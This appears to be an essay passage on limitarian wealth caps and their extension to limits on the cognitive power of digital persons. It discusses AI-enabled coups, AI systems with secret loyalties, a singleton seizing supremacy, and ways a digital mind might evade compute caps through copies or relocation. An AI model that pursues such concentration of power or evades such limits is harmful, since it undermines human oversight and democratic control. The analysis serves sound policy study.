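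*Why Limitarianism?* (Robeyns, 2023) uses an example to explain what a limit on wealth adds to the idea that everyone should have enough. Suppose three people have 10, 30 and 60 units of wealth, nobody should have less than 20, and 50 is enough to flourish fully. The poorest person needs 10 more units, which could come equally from the other two or entirely from the richest. Everyone ends up with enough either way, but a limitarian would take all 10 from the richest person, who would still have enough to flourish fully.

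Ingrid Robeyns' 2024 book, *Limitarianism*, sets two limits. The ethical limit is the most a person can justify keeping, about €1 million in the Netherlands. The political limit is the most a society should let anyone have, about 10 million in euros, dollars or pounds. Damborenea and Brouwer (2024) point out in *Review of Ingrid Robeyns' Limitarianism* that research on how much money people can benefit from supports the lower figure, while the higher one is an informed guess.

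Robeyns wrote in 2019 that limitarianism, as a tax policy, meant a top rate of 100 per cent. In the book she denies that it requires such a rate for income tax, since changes in institutions and attitudes could also keep fortunes down. In *Limitarianism and Capitalism* (2025), she calls the limit a "regulative ideal", which people have reason to pursue even if they never fully achieve it. She answers critics who call the idea communism by saying that she would keep markets and private property.

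### Incentives

According to Robeyns, economists broadly agree that income tax raises the most money when the top rate is about 70 per cent. Suppose a surgeon would earn another €1 million if she could keep 30 per cent of it, but would stop working if she could keep none. A 70 per cent tax on that income would raise €700,000, while a 100 per cent tax would raise nothing. Robeyns accepts that the argument from unmet needs then favours the lower rate. Her other argument for a limit, the democratic one, does not depend on revenue, so it could still favour 100 per cent.

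Studies of wealth taxes are little help in predicting how people would respond to a ceiling, because they measured responses to rates of a few per cent at most. In a comment on an essay by Claassen and Robeyns, a reader imagines a restaurateur whose third branch brings her to the limit, leaving her no financial reason to open a fourth. Other readers reply that people write doctorates and run corner shops for modest rewards, despite the risk and sleepless nights. That is a good answer to the claim that nobody would start a business, but a weaker one to the claim that successful owners would stop expanding. How much it would matter if they stopped depends on whether someone else would open the fourth restaurant.

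The economist Jean Drèze, in *Limitarianism and its limits* (2025), finds Robeyns persuasive overall but her reply on incentives unsatisfactory. He thinks a society might reasonably accept lower production in return for a fairer distribution of resources and power. This is a better defence of a cap than denying that it would lower production.

### Where to draw the line

The philosopher Lena Halldenius shares Robeyns's dislike of extreme wealth but argues that limitarianism fails on its own premises. Robeyns sets the riches line by how much money one person can use to live well, but her reasons for having a line concern society. Halldenius sees no reason why a line set that way should fit those reasons, because the sum at which more money stops benefiting someone may be far from the sum at which they start to distort elections. Anyone who accepts both of Robeyns's arguments could also support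 progressive taxes and better public services, which would reduce inequality below the line as well. Politicians also favour the comfortable middle class. When petrol prices rose, the Swedish government compensated car owners but not public transport users, although the cost of public transport had risen more.

Robeyns accepts that different reasons may call for different limits, and that a limit meant to protect democracy might have to depend on how much other people own. She also presents limitarianism as only one part of a theory of justice, alongside other rules for people below the limit. This answers the charge of mismatch, but the democratic limit still has no figure, because nobody has established how much wealth is too much for a democracy.

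Critics also call any threshold arbitrary. In a Dutch survey by Robeyns and colleagues, 96.5 per cent of respondents agreed that a household with a villa, a house in France and €70 million had more than it needed, but they disagreed widely about where "too much" began. Only about 5 per cent supported a cap on wealth, but they had all been told to assume that the rich had earned their money fairly and paid their taxes. The exact cutoff is arbitrary in most legal limits, including voting ages and the Roman limit of 500 iugera. Timmer's *Presumptive Limitarianism* argues that a limit can be justified because decision-makers disagree about what is fair or lack information about people's circumstances.

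A fixed sum would also change in value. At 3 per cent inflation, €10 million would buy in 20 years only what €5.5 million buys now. The philosopher Tammy Harel Ben Shahar suggests limiting the ratio between the richest and the poorest instead, so that the rich could gain only if the poor gained too. But choosing a ratio, such as the 10,000 to 1 that Long's plan allowed, is no less arbitrary than choosing a sum.

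### Rights to property

A libertarian would reject the cap at any level. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people have a right to whatever they acquired through voluntary exchange without force or fraud, however unequal the result. Claassen and Robeyns (2024) reply in *Can businesses flourish in a world with a cap on personal wealth?* that nobody deserves a huge fortune, because success depends on inborn talent, parents and the institutions of one's country.

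Nozick's claim, however, was about entitlement rather than desert, just as a lottery winner is entitled to the prize without deserving it. The reply would also count against a modest salary, which depends on talent and upbringing too. Robeyns has a stronger answer in her 2019 article, where she argues that many fortunes include profits from pollution that the owners never paid for. Nozick thought that people must make good past injustices. But that principle would justify charging particular polluters for the harm they did, whatever their wealth, and would give no reason to take an innocent billionaire's property.

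### What a straight cap would involve

Drèze finds it curious that Robeyns's discussion of practical steps leaves out the pros and cons of a straight cap. The main advantage is that a cap limits the size of a fortune however fast it grows.

The disadvantages come mostly from the 100 per cent rate. If an official overvalues a family company by €1 million, a 2 per cent tax costs the owner an extra €20,000 that year, while a cap costs the full million. Owners would have fifty times as much to gain from disputing valuations, hiding assets or moving abroad. They could also hold assets through nominees, as Indian landowners did. The state would collect most of the money once, so a cap would be a poor way to fund pensions or other annual spending. The payments would be largely in company shares, which the state would have to keep or sell to buyers below the limit.

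A ceiling is hardest to apply to a growing company. Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth €50 million and may keep only €10 million. If she sells the rest as ordinary shares, she has 20 per cent of the votes and the other owners can overrule her. Claassen and Robeyns would let her give up the right to profits but keep the right to vote. Meta's special shares already partly separate these two rights. The profit rights could go to a public fund that pays every citizen a dividend, to the employees, or to a foundation like those that control Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk in Denmark.

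Shares with ten votes each would not let the founder of a large company keep control. In a company worth €10 billion, a €10 million stake is 0.1 per cent of the shares and would carry about 1 per cent of the votes. The founder would need about a thousand votes per share to keep a majority, or a class of shares that carried only votes.

This arrangement makes a cap easier to reconcile with business, but it gives up much of the democratic argument. A founder with €10 million and full control of a company worth €1 trillion could still direct its lobbying and decide what its websites show voters. When a reader made this objection, Robeyns replied that the essay addressed only whether private companies could survive under a cap. She and Claassen do suggest giving control to workers, citizens or other affected groups as well, which matters more than the cap for anyone worried mainly about power.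 They think this would bring society closer to what limitarians want.

### Capping money or blocking its use

The philosopher Michael Walzer thought that inequality in one area of life is most objectionable when it leads to inequality in another. On this view, the state should let a billionaire keep his yacht but stop him from using his wealth to influence a minister. Another philosopher, Dean Machin, would let the very rich choose between paying a 100 per cent tax on wealth above the limit and losing some political rights.

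Robeyns replies that formal rules can't control much of the influence of the rich. A rich man who has given up his vote can still fund a think tank or call an official he knows. In *Why Limitarianism?* she acknowledges that her democratic argument assumes no institutional barrier can keep money out of politics. She also grants that good rules might leave too little inequality of influence to worry about, and that only evidence can settle whether they would.

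Some of the routes by which wealth becomes political influence are probably easier to control than others. Campaign money is the easiest, because governments can limit donations and fund parties themselves. Britain also bans paid political advertising on television and radio. American courts allow fewer such rules. The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that Congress could limit donations to candidates but not what people spend independently, and in 1981 it struck down a limit on donations to ballot-measure campaigns. California's billionaires could therefore lawfully spend hundreds of millions of dollars to defeat a tax on themselves. Private conversations and sponsored research are harder to regulate anywhere, and a government that tried might silence its critics.

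Rules that only partly block the political influence of money do less to restrain very large fortunes. Suppose that influence rises in proportion to spending, and that a man with €10 billion spends 1 per cent of it, or €100 million, on politics. If rules blocked nine tenths of the effect, he would still have as much influence as €10 million buys now, and €10 million is all that a person at Robeyns's limit owns. The real gap is probably smaller, since the hundredth advertisement persuades fewer people than the first. But the example supports Robeyns's view that the amount of money matters as well as how it can be used.

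A cap on wealth does not limit political spending. Someone at the limit who earns €700,000 from his investments cannot save it, so he could give it all to a political party without reducing his wealth. A cap on individuals also leaves companies as powerful as before. A company worth €100 billion could belong to 10,000 people with €10 million each, and it could still hire the same lobbyists and threaten to close the same factories. Long presented this as an advantage of his plan when he promised not to break up big companies.

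Private fortunes can also protect political freedom. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that dissenters in a market economy need to persuade only a few rich backers, whereas under socialism they would have to get money from the state they oppose. This is a serious objection to a low cap where the government already controls most of the press. It is a much weaker defence of fortunes in the hundreds of billions, because a few thousand people with €10 million each could also pay for an opposition newspaper.

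Strict rules on donations and media ownership would probably achieve most of what a wealth cap could in limiting the power of moderately rich people, without taking anyone's property. They would not be enough for the owners of the very largest fortunes, who get much of their power from controlling companies. A limit on voting control would reduce that power directly, even if founders stayed billionaires, whereas a wealth cap that let them keep their votes would leave it in place.

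## What the record suggests for limits on cognitive power

A cap on personal wealth would also limit a digital person's cognitive power, since she would have to pay for the compute to think faster, copy herself or enlarge her mind. No country limits how much cognitive power one person may have. Several writers have proposed parts of such a limit, mostly to address other concerns.

### Proposals

Shulman and Bostrom worry mainly that if digital minds had an equal right to a basic income and to vote, a population that copied itself quickly could exhaust the budget and win every election. To judge which restrictions would be fair, they ask what people would accept for themselves. If humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, states would probably ration permits or make parents deposit enough money beforehand to support each child. If people could duplicate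 themselves, a constitution might make the original share a single vote with the duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom think comparable rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

All of these rules limit copying, but none limits how capable a single mind may become. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises the paper for failing to distinguish a being who gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources from a large population that outweighs humans only in total. That criticism concerns welfare, but the distinction also matters for power. A thousand copies can do a thousand jobs and cast a thousand votes, so a rule that copies must share a vote would reduce their power. The rule would not affect a single mind running a thousand times faster than a human, because it already has only one vote, even though it can do a year's planning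 in about nine hours.

The extreme case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. One of his examples is a "transcending upload", a human mind that moves onto a computer and grows until it is superintelligent. Bostrom does not propose a limit on such minds. He thinks a good singleton could end arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. But a bad one would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees, and it might last forever.

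An authority enforcing a worldwide cap would need many of the powers of a singleton, as Bostrom defines it, because it would have to find and stop everyone who exceeded the limit, in any country. It could still be democratic, since Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton. But citizens would have to control it better than the Romans controlled the generals they had appointed to save them.

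*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a leader seize a state. He could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, build secret loyalties into systems that other institutions later use, or keep the most powerful systems to himself. Forethought recommends rules on what AI may help anyone do, wider access to powerful systems, and a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The last of these proposals is the closest to a limit on individual power, but it applies to the AI systems a person commands rather than to the person's own mind.

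### Thresholds in current law

Governments already use compute to decide which AI models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as building evidence for later regulation "without freezing" the technology.

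Other American proposals are similar. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found similar publication duties in bills from New York and Michigan, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around them. A 2026 federal draft would add regular outside audits for companies that exceed 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* classifies this draft as a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill.

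None of these thresholds is a ceiling, because a company that fulfils the duties may still train a model a thousand times larger. They would also miss most of what could make a digital person powerful, because they are based on the operations used to train a model, while a person's speed and number of copies depend on the operations used to run her. Someone could rent the hardware to run a million copies of an existing mind without training anything.

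The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, comes closer to a limit. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hold AI companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. The draft would bind companies rather than individuals, and a bound on the rate of growth would not cap capability itself. A company limited to doubling its models' capability each year would still reach about a thousand times the starting level in ten years.

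Anthropic's draft bill would limit the harm a model could do rather than its capability. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### The five methods applied to a mind

Temporary suspension would work like ostracism. Citizens or a court would return a digital person to human speed and a single copy for some years, while a trustee looked after her hardware, much as an ostracized Athenian kept his estate. But the community would have to suspend her before hearing the arguments, because at a thousand times human speed, the two months between the Athenians' two votes would give her about 167 years of thinking time, and the ten days an exile had to settle his affairs would give her about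 27. Suspending her first would make mistakes more likely.

A suspended person could also keep her influence through others. Cosimo de' Medici returned to Florence after a year because his supporters were still there, and a digital person could leave AI agents behind to run her businesses and campaign for her recall. A suspension would therefore have to cover every system that acted on her instructions. Even then it might end early, because a government under attack would be tempted to bring back its best strategist, much as the Athenians recalled Cimon when they needed someone to make peace with Sparta.

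Time-limited grants of compute would work like rotation in office. A public body might lend a scientist a large amount of compute for two years, then make her wait before applying again. When the grant ended, she would return the hardware but keep whatever she had gained with it, which might include secrets, new software and enough money to rent private capacity. A Roman consul could similarly keep his army after his one-year term ended.

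The holder of an expiring grant could also arrange for a copy of herself to receive the next one. Hand-picking a successor is one of the least reliable ways for a president to evade a term limit, but choosing a copy could be one of the most reliable, since the copy would start with the original's memories and aims. It might drift away from her as their experiences diverged, but perhaps not before the waiting period was over.

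A ceiling would limit how much compute one person may use. The obvious way to evade it is to divide the compute among several legal persons, as Licinius Stolo is said to have done with land by emancipating his son. Suppose the law lets each person use enough compute to run 100 minds at human speed. Someone who made 49 copies of themselves, and got the law to recognise each as a person, could run 5,000 if the copies cooperated. Since a copy is an adult from the start, they would not have to wait, as Indian landowners did, for sons to grow up before each could have a separate ceiling.

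A state could count copies of a mind together, as West Bengal counted a family's land. Shulman and Bostrom's shared vote applies the same idea to elections. Joint counting becomes unfair as the copies diverge, because a copy who has quarrelled with the original would still have to share one allowance with her. The law could release copies from the joint count after twenty calendar years of separate life. It would need to specify calendar years because a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would experience twenty years in about a week.

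The ceiling would also have to cover tools. If it applied only to the hardware that runs a person's own mind, she could rent AI systems to do the extra thinking. A rich human could do the same, and there is little reason to treat him differently. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A human with a million AI agents could be as dangerous as an upload with a million copies, even though they are different kinds of being.

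A rising charge would tax compute at higher rates the more of it a person used. The rates would need to be far above those of any wealth tax. If a digital person could double her capacity every year by reinvesting what she earned, the charge would have to take half of her capacity each year to stop her growing, or two thirds if she could triple it. Each person would stop growing at the size where the rate was high enough to offset her growth, so the fastest growers, whom others have most reason to fear, would end up the largest.

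A digital person could avoid the charge more easily than Swiss taxpayers avoid a wealth tax, by moving abroad over a network connection or spreading herself across thousands of small rented machines. But the state could use the revenue to buy compute for everyone else, which would narrow the gap even if the richest minds kept growing.

Separation would apply to minds that had merged, or to copies that shared their memories and acted as one. A court would order them to run separately, with no private channel between them. The companies split from Standard Oil hardly competed for years because the same shareholders owned them. Copies of one person might coordinate even without contact, since each could guess what the others would do by asking what she would do herself. Bostrom goes further and argues that individuals with the same values could together count as a single agency.

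A split works better when the parts have different interests, as AT&T and its former local companies did. Minds that were separate people before they merged might also pursue their own interests again after a split. But if two people had merged into one who remembered both lives, dividing her might end her existence, which no judge has had to consider when splitting a company.

### Where the comparison breaks down

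A president who leaves office or a founder who pays a wealth tax is still the same person, but taking compute from a digital person could change who she is, depending on how the state did it. Slowing her down would leave her thoughts intact, but she would fall behind the rest of the world. Pausing her copies would interrupt their lives, though they could resume later. Shrinking an enlarged mind might destroy memories, skills or attachments that no longer fit.

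Limits on speed and copying are therefore easier to defend than limits on the size of an existing mind. Limits are also easier to defend if they come early, because people who had already grown into their extra capacity would have a stronger complaint than the landowners who lost land to Tiberius Gracchus's commission.

Death also limited the power of people such as Marius and Cosimo de' Medici, but a digital person need not die. A limit with a 2 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 55 per cent chance of lasting through a thirty-year career but only about a 0.2 per cent chance of lasting three centuries. The problem could arise even without uploading. Forethought warns that a human coup leader could stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue his goals.

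The person under the limit may also be cleverer than the people enforcing it. Aristotle wanted to exempt anyone of incomparable virtue, and a digital person might argue for her own exemption better than anyone could argue against it. She could also look for loopholes, and Forethought expects advanced AI to be good at finding weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Simple rules are therefore safer than rules that depend on judgement. An inspector can count chips or read an electricity meter without having to out-argue the owner, much as citizens can count a president's terms.

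Counting helps only if someone will act on the result. As Forethought points out, even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to obey. Blaise Compaoré lost power once Burkina Faso's army turned against him. If AI systems loyal to one person replaced all these people, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing. This is the most serious difference from the past, because the historical limits all relied on people who could withhold their help.

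Enforcers could also use AI. Forethought wants auditors and legislators to have access to advanced systems, so that no small group has them to itself. But enforcers would need to be sure that their own systems had no secret loyalties. If one developer were far ahead of the others, the only organisation that knew enough to check might be that developer, which enforcers would have the most reason to doubt.

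### A spending limit that has to shrink

Fifty-four acres is the same area now as it was in 1972, although farmers may get more from it, but a fixed amount of money buys far more AI thinking each year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

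At the first price, someone with $10 million, roughly the most that Ingrid Robeyns would let anyone own, could have bought answers to 33 million such questions. At the second price, the same person could have bought 25 billion. Under a wealth cap, this person would have counted as equally powerful on both dates.

A spending limit meant to keep capability constant has to fall as fast as the cost of that capability. At a rate of 13-fold a year, a limit of $1 million a year would have to fall 169-fold in two years, to about $5,900. Legislatures seldom act that quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, according to Hashim and colleagues, and in that time the cost would fall about 47-fold.

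Cheaper hardware accounts for only part of this. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls six times as fast as the price of compute. If they are comparing rates of decline, compute becomes about 1.5 times cheaper each year, or 2.4 times cheaper in two years. That leaves a factor of about 70 to explain. Some of it comes from better models that need fewer operations for the same score, and some from competition, which drives down the high prices companies can charge when a level of performance is new. A limit set in operations instead of dollars would therefore still have to shrink, perhaps by a factor in the tens over two years.

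Operations are not a stable unit either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which a count of operations leaves out. On average, then, the same number of operations supported almost 1.8 times as much work by agents as a year earlier.

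The cost of a newly reached score initially falls faster than the average rate. Roodman and Bye found that it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slowed evenly between those two rates, the cost would fall about 350-fold over the two years. A limit on the most powerful minds would concern the newest capabilities, so it would have to shrink faster than the average suggests.

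All these figures depend on what one measures. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a different set of tests and found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted posted prices for model quality and found that they fell by only about half each year. It also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use many more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and companies charge for.

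| What is measured | Fall per year | A $1 million limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | $5,900 |
| Price of a given benchmark performance (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | $10,000 to $40,000 |
| Posted price, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | $232,000 |
| Price per completed task (Zhu) | None | $1 million |

The first row is probably the best guide for a limit on powerful people, because someone trying to get the most thinking out of a fixed allowance would look for the cheapest adequate model, which is what Roodman and Bye track. An ordinary customer may pay far more. But Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks only roughly represent useful work, so the true figure could be well below 169.

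The uncertainty would give whoever chose the benchmarks power over how much cognitive power people were allowed, and the richest people would have a strong reason to lobby over the choice. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated price trend changed enough to alter a two-year limit by a factor of about 2.7.

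A state could avoid some of this by capping each person's share of all available compute. The limit would then adjust automatically as hardware improved. A cap on shares also fits the purpose better, because power depends on how far ahead of others someone is. With a cap of 0.001 per cent, it would take a thousand people working together to control 1 per cent of the total. But officials would need a fairly complete count of the world's chips. A person with a secret, more efficient design for her mind would also get more out of her share than anyone else, and the price figures suggest that better software can matter more than better hardware.

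### The case against a cap

Any cap could waste talent, which was the complaint about petalism in Syracuse. A scientist who thinks at a thousand times human speed could do forty years of research in about two weeks, not counting time spent on experiments. If a cap held her to ten times human speed, the same work would take four years, and people might die in the meantime of a disease she could have cured.

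The loss would be smaller if other people used the compute she gave up. Many researchers can share a problem that divides into parts, but some problems may need one mind that understands the whole. Temporary grants for particular projects could allow work on some of those problems, although Rome's experience shows how easily exceptions multiply in an emergency.

The capped person would also lose experienced time. Shulman and Bostrom think that this, rather than clock time, is what counts when judging how much a digital mind gains from a longer life. If so, someone held to ten times human speed instead of a thousand would lose 990 years of life in every calendar year, more than any land ceiling took from anyone. Supporters of a cap can reply that the same hardware could give those years to other digital people, who have an equal claim to them. That reply is strong only if the state passes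 the compute on instead of leaving the hardware idle.

A further objection is that a person's mind should be her own. Free countries do not limit how much anyone may learn, and a government able to inspect and slow down minds could use that power against its critics. Shulman and Bostrom's test of what humans would accept for themselves partly supports this objection. People would probably accept limits on duplicating themselves, but they have never accepted a limit on how well they may think. But they have never met anyone who could outthink them a thousand times over, so the test is more informative about copying than about speed. Refusing to sell someone more hardware is also much less invasive than taking away the hardware she already runs on.

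Limiting what people may do with cognitive power would avoid most of these problems. Forethought proposes that AI systems refuse to help anyone break the law, get around a developer's security or plant secret loyalties in AI systems. It also proposes that military orders pass through several officials and that armed forces use AI from several independent developers. These rules resemble attempts to stop people from using wealth to buy political influence, and they would not limit how fast anyone could think.

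But rules on acts would be hard to apply. Forethought points out that some preparations for a coup look like ordinary lobbying, and that a search for software flaws can serve either defence or attack. A dangerous pattern might appear only across many separate requests. The rules would also need enforcers still strong enough to act after a violation. A cap is meant to protect those enforcers, so rules on acts can't fully replace it.

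Another alternative is wider access, which would make less powerful people stronger without weakening anyone. Forethought proposes sharing most strategic abilities widely but restricting weapons research to a few government bodies that watch one another, because terrorists could use that research too. Even if everyone can use the same model, someone who can afford to run a million copies of it still has an enormous advantage.

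The case for a cap is therefore fairly narrow. It is strongest at the point where one person, together with her copies and AI agents, could overpower everyone who enforces the other rules, but nobody knows where that point is. Below it, wider access and rules on what people may do would probably do less harm than a cap. A very high limit on each person's share of compute would burden almost nobody if it took effect before anyone was close to it.

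A limit on cognitive power would have to apply in more than one country, because a digital person could move. Bostrom warns that creating a single world order by force could be costly and dangerous while several strong powers oppose it. An agreement among the countries that make or house most of the world's advanced chips would be less ambitious. Each country could also check whether the others were making exceptions for their own citizens.
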